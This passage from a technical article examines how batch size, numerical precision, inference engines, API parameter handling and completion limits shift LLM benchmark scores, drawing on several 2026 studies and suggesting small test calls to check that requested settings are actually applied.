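These demonstration kernels were largely unoptimized. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, have since adopted the approach. *LLM-42* (2026) still reports a substantial performance penalty and suggests this is why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification rather than serving customers. A 60% slowdown may be acceptable for a benchmark run of a few hundred questions, but a company that serves millions of users has much less reason to accept it. Evaluators who use an API will therefore usually get ordinary kernels.

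Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model to be more decisive by penalizing small gaps between its top two logits. The share of GSM8K responses that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The training made near-ties rarer but didn't remove them, so it can't guarantee identical outputs.

### How far hardware and batch size move a score

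Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark accuracy by testing two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, under greedy decoding in vLLM. They ran each model in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The number of GPUs matters because vLLM splits each computation among them and then adds up their partial results.

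The table shows results for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the 12 scores. The last column gives the standard deviation of response length under BF16, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
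| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the abstract is a standard deviation, reported as 9.15 in the results, so the gap between the best and worst scores must be larger. Twelve scores with that standard deviation span at least 17.5 points. An AIME score can only change in steps of 3.33 points, so the best and worst configurations were at least six problems, or 20 points, apart. The figure of 9,000 tokens is also an average standard deviation, not a maximum difference.

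The greedy score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME's 30 problems varied about as much as the percentage of heads in 30 fair coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Much of this variation comes from AIME's small size. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's BF16 scores had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although 99.6% of its responses differed somewhere between configurations. The standard deviation was 1.59 points for the other reasoning model and below 1 point for both chat models.

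Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning models vary more than chat models. Their responses are much longer, and their top two tokens often have almost the same probability. Length probably matters mainly because of what happens after the responses diverge. On AIME in BF16, all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses also diverged, after 82 tokens on average, compared with 46 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reasoning model then had up to 32,768 tokens in which to try another method, catch or miss a mistake, or reach the limit. The chat models had at most 2,048, which also helps explain why their response lengths varied so little. In addition, a chat model's score has less room to change if the model fails most AIME problems in any configuration.

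Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in accuracy across configurations, although token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S and slightly more with small batches. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the hardware by adding or subtracting a few points.

### FP32 and LayerCast

Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminated the variation. On MATH-500, the share of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses that differed between configurations fell from 99.6% to either 2.2% or 5.8% (the paper reports both figures). FP32 still rounds, but its errors are so small that they rarely reverse the ranking of two tokens. But it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

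Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, an addition to vLLM that stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the engine uses it. All the arithmetic happens in FP32, but memory use is 34% lower than with full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged. The method does not make a model more accurate or recover detail lost when the weights were rounded to BF16.

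LayerCast and batch-invariant kernels solve slightly different problems. Batch-invariant kernels can give bit-for-bit identical results at any batch size, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that results may still differ on another GPU or software version. LayerCast allows the order of addition to change but makes the effect very small, which also helps when two laboratories use different hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but they prefer random sampling with several runs if there is enough computing power.

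Their sampling results support that advice. At a temperature of 0.7, they averaged R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME accuracy over repeated runs in each of six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation across the six averages was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. They attribute this variation largely to numerical precision, but in FP32 the standard deviation was 1.2 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64, so with 64 runs it was higher than in BF16. Most of the remaining variation was probably ordinary sampling noise.

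### When changed text changes the score

Verma separated the two effects in several experiments on open-weight models in vLLM. In the first, Verma used greedy decoding and sent Qwen3-8B the same prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the response from the batch of 8 differed, starting at token 58, and this difference did not reappear when Verma repeated the series five times. The result shows that the batch can change a greedy response, but testing one prompt isn't enough to measure how often this happens.

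Mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to rounding differences. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a rounding difference could in principle change which sub-networks process the token. In five repeats of the same test, gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8 different responses across the five batch settings, while the two ordinary Qwen3 models gave one and two. The cause is unknown because Verma did not record the router's choices and the models differ in other ways.

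A larger experiment changed the attention backend, the set of kernels that computes attention. Switching from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed the text of Qwen3-8B's responses to 52.0% of 256 GSM8K questions with a 256-token limit, and to 55.1% with a 512-token limit. Repeated runs with the same backend differed on 0.86% of questions, so the switch caused nearly all of the change. The switch also changed 39.1% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 43.0% of those from Mistral-7B.

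Accuracy changed far less. Under the 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% on one backend and 92.6% on the other, a difference of six questions. Verma did not repeat this comparison on other questions, so the difference does not show that either backend is better.

For prefix caching, Verma did repeat the measurement, on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. The table compares both experiments.

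| Change | Model | Responses with changed text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention to FlashInfer | Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | +2.3 points |
| Prefix caching on | Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.1 points |
| Prefix caching on | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.9 points |
| Prefix caching on | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.0 points |

Most changed responses reached the same result in slightly different words. Others changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but these largely cancelled out, so the average score can be stable even when some individual answers change. With prefix caching, 1.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right, which gives the net change of −0.1 points.

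GSM8K is easy for these models, so most small changes in their reasoning still lead to the right answer. On a hard AIME problem that a model solves about half the time, a change in reasoning is much more likely to change the outcome. AIME also has only 30 problems, so gains and losses are less likely to cancel out. This probably explains much of why Verma found small shifts and Yuan and colleagues found large ones. Rounding is therefore a concern when comparing two greedy scores on AIME, but on a benchmark with a thousand easy questions it will usually matter less than the other settings.

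### Requests to a shared endpoint

An evaluator who uses a shared API cannot see the batch size, the kernels or the hardware. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical AI agents, measured how much models' decisions changed between identical runs. At temperature zero the instability disappeared for three of four models run locally, while gpt-oss-20b on a hosted service still showed a little (0.023 on a scale where zero means no change). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

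*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed test of hosted models. Zhu and Zhang wanted to use a language model as a judge that reads part of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and estimates whether it will end in the right answer. They preregistered how stable the judge had to be, so they could not relax the thresholds later. The judge was Qwen3.7-Plus, accessed through a shared API at temperature zero with reasoning switched off. It failed two tests, and the project went no further.

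In the first test, the judge rated four solutions to each problem, and Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements during the same session. They compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.400, below the required 0.90. In the second test, they sent 100 requests to rank ten solutions, then sent byte-for-byte identical requests at least 24 hours later. The judge returned the same ranking 78 times, below the required 99.

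The judge's output changed only slightly between repeats in both tests. In the first, the probabilities typically moved by less than 0.01, but many of the solutions were practically tied, so these small changes reordered them. Zhu and Zhang attribute the near-ties to their problem set, in which the four solutions were usually all right or all wrong. In the second test, the top-ranked solution stayed the same in 95 of 100 cases, and 98.6% of pairs kept their order. A complete ranking of ten items is a very strict test, because a single swap counts as a failure. These numbers therefore can't be converted into lost points on a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, where only the final letter counts and a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens first.

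In follow-up experiments, Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 ranking requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days, so the overnight gap did not cause the disagreement. A second round over five days gave nearly the same result. Four models from different developers showed similar instability, with median same-day agreement of 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral.

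Evaluators often try to guard against such changes by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that usually has a date in its name. This protects against a silent switch to a newer model. Anthropic states that the weights behind a given model ID stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Even without such updates, the batch changes from one request to the next. Zhu and Zhang used dated snapshots of Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-4.1, and both were among the models that failed to repeat their rankings.

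Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the setup that produced the response. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed the same throughout the tests, but the rankings still changed. OpenAI's took 19 values in a single day, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than responses with different ones (88.4%). The Qwen and Mistral services returned no fingerprint. Fingerprints are worth recording because they can reveal a change of setup, but a constant fingerprint does not show that outputs are repeatable.

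Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, using vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Excluding malformed replies, repeated rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%, close to the rate for the best hosted service. It is unclear why this differs from the 1,000 identical responses that Thinking Machines Lab obtained, because the two tests used different models, GPUs and software, and Zhu and Zhang tried only one setup. Their result shows that switching on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical outputs. An evaluator who needs them should test for them while the server is as busy as it will be during the benchmark.

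## When the settings requested are not the settings applied

An API can apply a parameter, reject it, ignore it or change it. If an evaluator requests temperature zero from Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's own API returns an error. The same request sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, gets a normal answer, but the temperature has no effect. Ollama, which runs open-weight models on one's own computer, does take the top-scoring token at every step when the temperature is zero, but by default it first lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

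When a parameter is ignored or altered, the run still finishes, the score looks plausible, and the evaluator reports settings that the model never used. This is worse than a rejected parameter, which the evaluator notices at once.

### Closed models that reject sampling parameters

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026, Anthropic's models do not support the sampling settings temperature, top-p and top-k, according to AWS's documentation page *Claude Opus 4.7*. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic specifies that the default values cause no error, but any other value returns a 400 error (invalid request).

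AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the permitted values for another model. If a request includes temperature, it must be 1.0, and top-p must be at least 0.99 but below 1.0. Top-k is unavailable. The top-p of 0.95 that NVIDIA's guide lists for four families of open-weight models would therefore be too low.

The restriction still applies to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises leaving out all three parameters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), these parameters can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other temperatures, but Anthropic is retiring the older models that do, with Sonnet 4.5 scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026.

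Opus 4.7 and its successors also return an error if the evaluator sets a fixed reasoning budget in tokens, which older Claude models accepted. They use adaptive thinking, in which the model determines when and how much to reason, and the evaluator can only choose an effort level. The evaluator can't switch reasoning off on Fable 5.2. Prompt instructions don't reliably prevent reasoning either. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 usually followed instructions such as "answer directly without deliberating", but that Fable 5.2 kept reasoning at medium effort and above.

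The default effort level is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. An evaluator who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the effort level therefore raises it by one level, and no error or warning reveals the change. Defaults also determine whether a model reasons at all. Opus 4.8 reasons only if the request enables it, while Fable 5.2 reasons by default, so running both with default settings would compare a model without reasoning to one with it.

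OpenAI has a similar rule for GPT-5.2. Its documentation allows temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is "none", so a request that sets them fails whenever the model is supposed to reason. The rule needs to be checked again for later models. TanStack, which maintains a library for calling models from web applications, gives an example that requests a temperature of 0.3 from GPT-6.1 Sol. The example shows how the library writes the request, but not whether the model applies the setting.

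Google has deprecated the sampling parameters, and some Gemini models accept the values but ignore them. Gemini 3 Flash evidently did apply temperature in the *StepBench* tests, because changing it changed how many answers were unreadable, but other Gemini models may not.

Running every model at temperature zero is therefore often impossible when a comparison includes closed models. *PerfArena* requested zero wherever an API allowed it, which mixes greedy scores with sampled ones. Temperature 1.0 is easier to apply everywhere, because Anthropic's models accept it, but it is higher than the developers of some open-weight models recommend.

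Temperature zero causes loops in some reasoning models, and AWS notes that it never guaranteed identical responses on Claude, so giving it up is a smaller loss than it may seem.

### Routers that drop or translate settings

Providers use different names for the same setting. In TanStack's library, the completion limit is called "max_output_tokens" for OpenAI's models and "num_predict" for Ollama, where it belongs to a separate group of options. Routers and client libraries often offer one set of parameters and translate them for each provider, but some settings can be dropped in the process.

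For Opus 4.7, OpenRouter (2026) drops temperature, top-p and top-k, so a request that Anthropic would reject succeeds. It also accepts a reasoning budget but ignores it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Sonnet 5 and includes an example in which setting a budget of 10,000 tokens has the same effect as turning reasoning on without a budget. This lets application developers switch models without breaking their programs, but it also means that evaluators can't infer from a log of successful requests at temperature 0 that the model ran at that temperature.

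Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored the "reasoning.effort" parameter on Claude 4.6 and newer models, and only "verbosity" set the effort level. An evaluator who used "reasoning.effort" to compare low and high effort before that date probably ran both at the default level. Both parameters now work, so the same code can produce different scores before and after the change. If a request contains both, "verbosity" takes precedence.

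OpenRouter replaces "minimal" effort with "low", and replaces "xhigh" with "high" for models that lack the higher level. LiteLLM, another translation layer, maps all five effort levels for Opus 4.7 to the same adaptive thinking mode, according to its *Day 0 Support*. That mode does not itself specify a level, so anyone comparing levels through LiteLLM should check that the amount of reasoning changes.

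Different services can handle a request differently even when it has no reasoning settings. Sonnet 5 reasons by default on Anthropic's API, but OpenRouter describes reasoning as opt-in for all Anthropic models. If that description is accurate, an evaluator who relies on the defaults would test Sonnet 5 with reasoning on Anthropic's API and without it on OpenRouter.

Intermediate software can also send a parameter that the model doesn't accept. Staff of the coding tool Cursor confirmed such a bug in a user forum thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. Cursor still sent a temperature setting to Opus 4.7 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and the requests failed.

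Epoch AI discovered by comparing scores that one provider was not applying the requested effort level. It ran gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond through several providers at each of the model's three effort levels, averaging four runs per result. On Amazon Bedrock, the model performed the same at every level because Bedrock did not receive the correct level from OpenRouter. Someone who saw only the Bedrock results could easily have concluded that extra reasoning does not help gpt-oss.

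A provider can also change a setting it received correctly. Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut off some responses before they reached the requested completion limit, because the providers' real limits were lower than advertised.

### API formats and lost reasoning

The API format can affect the score even if every setting reaches the model. Most providers offer an endpoint that follows OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so evaluators can test many models with the same code. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API implementation and the standard Chat Completions API. In tau-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent and talks to a simulated user over many turns. OpenAI has reported a gain of up to 3% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses format.

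A likely explanation for MiniMax's result is that the standard format drops the model's reasoning between turns. The model then receives its earlier messages and tool calls without the reasoning behind them, and has to work out its plan again. This would matter much less on a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, where each question takes a single turn. MiniMax reported the 23 points for its own model, so they can't be used to correct other models' scores.

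Claude models return their reasoning in blocks, which the harness has to send back unchanged on later turns. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to an older model such as Opus 5.5, Anthropic's API drops the blocks that the older model can't read, but the request still succeeds. The API also drops Fable 5.2's blocks if they come from an unlinked account. With an optional header, the response lists each dropped block.

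If a harness edits earlier messages, for example to shorten a long history, and then sends back reasoning blocks that came after the edited part, Fable 5.2 returns an error by default. The evaluator can tell the API to drop those blocks instead, but the model then works without that reasoning. An agent's score may therefore depend on how the harness shortens the history, as well as on the model.

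### Five engines with the same weights

Self-hosting avoids routers, but inference engines also have their own defaults. Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. They tested the models on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (a test of factual knowledge) and LiveCodeBench v6 (a set of programming problems).

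Pape and colleagues held everything else as constant as they could. They ran all models with greedy decoding and 16-bit weights (FP16) on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, one request at a time. The completion limit was 2,048 tokens for ordinary models and 32,768 for reasoning models. They added the chat markers to the prompts so that the engines would not apply their own templates. The table shows the gap, in points, between the highest and lowest scores for each model and benchmark.

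| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B (reasoning) | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

On GSM8K, each of three models scored almost the same on every engine. R1 Distill scored 78.47% on the reference and between 78.24% and 78.32% on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, but 73.54% on LMDeploy and 61.87% on Ollama. It answered 219 fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly on Ollama than on the reference. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 84% on every engine except Ollama, where it scored 74.30%.

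No engine is a safe choice for every model. Ollama had the best average rank of all six implementations for Qwen3 30B, although the scores were often very close. Across all models and benchmarks, the reference had the best average rank, but vLLM would have ranked first if Pape and colleagues had left out either GSM8K or Qwen3 Thinking 30B.

### An extra start token and a repetition penalty

Pape and colleagues traced most of the large gaps to two hidden defaults. The first adds a start token, a special token that some models expect at the beginning of the text. The prompts already followed each model's template, including any start token, but Ollama added another, even in the mode that should leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for R1 Distill. Qwen3 templates have no start token, so this problem didn't affect Qwen3 4B.

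The second default is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1. In its usual form, a repetition penalty $r$ changes the logit $z$ of every token that has recently appeared:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/r & \text{if } z > 0 \\ z \cdot r & \text{if } z \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model needs to copy the number 24 from an earlier step. "24" has a logit of 20, and "26", which has not appeared yet, has a logit of 19. Without a repetition penalty, greedy decoding picks "24". A penalty of 1.1 lowers the logit of "24" to 18.2, so greedy decoding picks "26". Mathematical working constantly repeats numbers and variable names, so such errors have many chances to occur. The evaluator who requested temperature zero got greedy decoding, but the engine applied it to altered logits.

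Pape and colleagues removed each default separately. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model and engine | Correction | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Change on GSM8K | Change on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | start token removed | 74.30% | 82.64% | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | penalty set to 1.0 | 74.30% | 75.97% | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| R1 Distill, Ollama | start token removed | 61.87% | 69.22% | +7.35 | +2.02 |
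| R1 Distill, Ollama | penalty set to 1.0 | 61.87% | 73.54% | +11.67 | +1.52 |
| R1 Distill, LMDeploy | start token removed | 73.54% | 78.24% | +4.70 | 0.00 |

For R1 Distill on LMDeploy, removing the start token closed nearly the whole gap to the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama, the two gains add up to 10.01 points, close to the 9.93-point gap. For R1 Distill on Ollama, they add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. Removing either default may fix a question that the model got wrong because of both.

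Setting the penalty to 1.0 changed some of Qwen3 4B's answers but not its accuracy on either benchmark. The same default can therefore lower one model's accuracy by almost 12 points and leave another's unchanged. Qwen3 4B leads R1 Distill on GSM8K by 12.4 points on the reference implementation and by 28.9 on Ollama, so using the same engine for both models would not have made the comparison fair.

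People often use repetition penalties to prevent loops, a known problem for R1 Distill under greedy decoding. On GPQA Diamond, R1 Distill's responses were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on the reference. The penalty may have broken up some loops, but accuracy was still lower on Ollama, at 27.27% compared with 33.33% on the reference.

Repeating the run gives a more precise estimate of the score but does not reveal that a hidden default has made the score wrong. R1 Distill returned the same GSM8K score on Ollama with all twelve seeds. At a temperature of 0.7, its score was 61.70%, nearly the same as with greedy decoding, and on a different GPU, the NVIDIA L40, it was 61.71%.

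### Differences that remain after the corrections

Engines still differ in how they do the arithmetic. When Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimizations for three of the models, some scores rose and others fell. Without prefix caching, R1 Distill gained 3.54 points on GPQA Diamond with Ollama but lost 0.51 with llama.cpp. Without CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations to save time, scores on the same benchmark changed by up to 1.52 points.

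LMDeploy also breaks ties between equally probable tokens differently from the reference. The reference uses vocabulary order, but in LMDeploy the choice depends on the timing of parallel threads and can be arbitrary. This is an exception to Horace He's argument that thread timing plays no part in ordinary inference. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow the reference rule, R1 Distill's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 3.54 points. In most other settings, the fix had little or no effect.

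On GPQA Diamond, a shift of 3.54 points is a net change of seven questions. Shifts of this size don't show that an optimization makes a model better or worse when they go in no consistent direction. Removing the hidden defaults had a more consistent effect, raising the score in almost every case that Pape and colleagues tested, apart from Qwen3 4B.

Pape and colleagues found that the five models kept the same order as on the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA Diamond on LMDeploy, where R1 Distill led Qwen3 4B by 35.86% to 35.35%. On the reference, Qwen3 4B had led by 35.86% to 33.33%. The rankings were stable mostly because the gaps between the models were large, so the result is weak evidence that models with similar scores would keep their order.

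Engine choice also affected safety results. On JailbreakBench, which measures how often harmful requests get past a model's safety training, the success rate of attacks on R1 Distill varied by 8.9 points between engines.

Readers of published results often can't tell which engine produced them. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 that ran open-weight text models. Of the 2,257 papers without a link to code, only 36% named the engine. About 63% of the papers' GitHub repositories listed the software the code depends on, which would at least help someone reconstruct the setup.

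### Checking settings with small test calls

An evaluator can find most of these problems by sending a few dozen short requests before a benchmark run. The simplest test is to send the exact settings planned for the run and check whether the API returns an error. If the request succeeds, the evaluator still has to check that each setting changes the output as expected.

| Setting | Test | Sign of a problem |
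|---|---|---|
| Temperature | ask an open question ten times at 0 and ten times at 1 | answers vary just as much at 0 |
| Reasoning effort | run ten hard questions at the lowest and highest levels | similar numbers of reasoning tokens |
| Reasoning budget | set a small budget on a hard question | reasoning runs far past the budget |
| Completion limit | request a very long output | response stops short of the limit, with a length stop reason |
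| Start token | compare the engine's prompt token count with the model's own tokenizer | one token too many |
| Repetition penalty | run greedy decoding with the penalty omitted and then set to 1.0 | responses differ from the start |

Testing whether an API applies the temperature setting requires a question with many reasonable answers, such as "Name an animal." Suppose the most common answer has a probability of 50% at temperature 1. If the API ignored a request for temperature 0 and used temperature 1 instead, ten requests would all return that answer only about once in a thousand such tests ($0.5^{10}$). Ten identical answers at temperature 0 therefore suggest that the setting works, provided the answers vary at temperature 1.

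Rounding differences can complicate this test by changing a long chain of thought even under greedy decoding. Evaluators should therefore use the lowest effort level and a question that needs little thought. A few different answers at temperature 0 don't prove that the API ignored the setting, but ten varied answers at both temperatures are strong evidence that it did.

The number of reasoning tokens is a better check than accuracy of whether the requested effort level was applied. With ten questions, a difference in accuracy between two levels could easily be chance, but the number of reasoning tokens usually differs a lot if the questions are hard. Comparing token counts would probably have revealed the missing effort level on Amazon Bedrock without a full benchmark run. If omitting the effort level produces about as much reasoning as "high", the default is probably "high".

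For self-hosted engines, the evaluator can also run about twenty prompts with greedy decoding through both the engine and the transformers library, which serves as the reference. Long responses will eventually diverge because of rounding, but if most diverge within the first few words, a changed prompt or a hidden penalty becomes a more likely cause. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama diverged from the reference as early as the 12th token.

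Some services also report which settings a model supports. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Models API has listed whether each model allows users to turn reasoning off. A harness can check this automatically before sending a request, but the list covers only Anthropic's API, not how a router handles the same parameter. The tests should therefore use the same route as the benchmark, and evaluators should repeat them before each run, because a router can change how it translates a setting even when the model stays the same.

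## How completion limits and reasoning budgets change scores

A completion limit can lower a score by truncating responses, or cutting them off before the model finishes, even if the API applies the limit exactly as requested. Reasoning tokens usually count against the limit and come before the answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a final answer of 200, the answer fits if the model reasons for 3,000 tokens. If it reasons for 4,000, the engine stops it about halfway through the answer, and if its reasoning needs 4,096 or more, the response contains no answer. The engine enforces the limit, but the prompt normally doesn't mention it, so the model doesn't shorten its reasoning to fit.

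Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every response hit the limit, and the average response was 256 tokens of reasoning with no answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the answer extractor sometimes found the right number in the unfinished reasoning.

### Accuracy at a given limit

Let $L$ be the number of tokens a response needs to finish, and $B$ the limit. If the evaluator counts truncated responses as wrong, accuracy is

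$$A(B) = P(L \le B) \times P(\text{correct} \mid L \le B)$$

$P(L \le B)$ is the share of responses that finish, and $P(\text{correct} \mid L \le B)$ is the accuracy among those responses. A model can score badly because it gets questions wrong or because it runs out of tokens, and the score alone doesn't show which. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
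|---|---|---|
| Finished at the lower limit | 98 | 80 |
| Right at the lower limit | 78 | 72 |
| Accuracy among finished responses | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Right at a higher limit | 79 | 84 |

X leads Y by six points at the lower limit but trails it by five at the higher one. With the extra tokens, Y got twelve more answers right and X only one more, because X had almost always finished within the lower limit.

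An evaluator who has only the lower-limit results might compare accuracy among finished responses instead. That would put Y ahead, but it would also overstate Y's score by six points, because the responses that finish early are mostly answers to easier questions. A safer approach is to work out how much truncation could have cost. At worst, all truncated responses would have been wrong anyway, and at best, all would have been right:

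$$A(B) \le A(\infty) \le A(B) + P(L > B)$$

X would therefore score between 78% and 80% without a limit, and Y between 72% and 92%. These ranges overlap, so the results under the lower completion limit can't show which model is more capable.

### Two sweeps on GSM8K

Verma raised the limit step by step in two experiments on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. Both apparently ran without thinking mode, which would explain the short responses.

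| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy, first sweep | Truncated, first sweep | Accuracy, second sweep | Mean tokens used, second sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% | | |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% | | |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% | | |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% | | |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% | 93.25% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | | | 93.25% | 290.7 |
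| 4,096 | | | 93.18% | 293.3 |

At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% counted as right. At least 10 points of that accuracy must have come from truncated responses. Verma noticed in a related experiment that some responses continued after the marked final answer, so the engine may have cut them off when the answer was already there. If the extractor also reads truncated responses, the formula needs a second term:

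$$A(B) = P(L \le B)\,P(\text{correct} \mid L \le B) + P(L > B)\,P(\text{correct} \mid L > B)$$

Most of the change happened between 128 and 512 tokens. In a direct comparison on 512 of the questions, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answers wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on the full set changed seven answers, correcting none and making one correct answer wrong.

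The average response took about 290 tokens, but 3% of responses still hit a limit of 512. An evaluator who sets the limit a little above the average length will therefore truncate many responses. A generous limit adds little to token use. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by only 1%, because nearly all the responses had already ended by themselves.

Harder questions require much higher token limits. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper evaluation on GPQA Diamond, and it excluded providers with lower limits. A limit that suits one model on one benchmark is a poor guide to the limit needed for a different model or benchmark.

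### Truncation and wrong reasoning

Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, used the stop reason to sort the errors of three reasoning models on 15 competition problems. The models ran in 4-bit form with greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Of the 45 responses, 12 ended normally, and 11 of those were right. The models gave 11 right answers in total, so the identity holds exactly:

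$$\frac{12}{45} \times \frac{11}{12} = \frac{11}{45} \approx 24\%$$

With 33 responses truncated, the models' accuracy without a limit could be anywhere from 24% to 98%, so the test gives almost no information about what they can do with enough tokens. The figure of 11 correct out of 12 finished responses is also doubtful. It allows only one wrong answer, but Rathva describes a problem on which all three models ended normally and gave the same wrong answer.

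One problem, whose correct answer is 797, shows why the stop reason is useful. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, QwQ-32B ran out of tokens, and the extractor took 16,777,192, a number from the middle of the working, as its answer. With 8,192 tokens, the model finished with 505 tokens left. It checked its candidate answer of 34, correctly found that it was wrong, and submitted it anyway. Both runs count as errors, but only the first was a truncation error.

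A length-limit stop reason doesn't prove that the model would have answered correctly with more tokens. The model may have been reasoning toward a wrong answer, or stuck in a loop that would have continued until it reached any higher limit.

### Stopping the reasoning and forcing an answer

Evaluators and developers have four main ways to control how much a model reasons.

| Control | How it works | Is the length guaranteed? |
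|---|---|---|
| Completion limit | the engine stops the whole response | yes, but the answer may be missing |
| Reasoning budget with a forced close | the software ends the reasoning at the budget, and the model then answers | yes, and the model still gives an answer |
| Effort level | the model has learned to reason more or less at each level | no |
| Request in the prompt | the prompt names a number of tokens or asks for brevity | no |

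In a forced close, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, sometimes with a sentence saying that time is short. The model then has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

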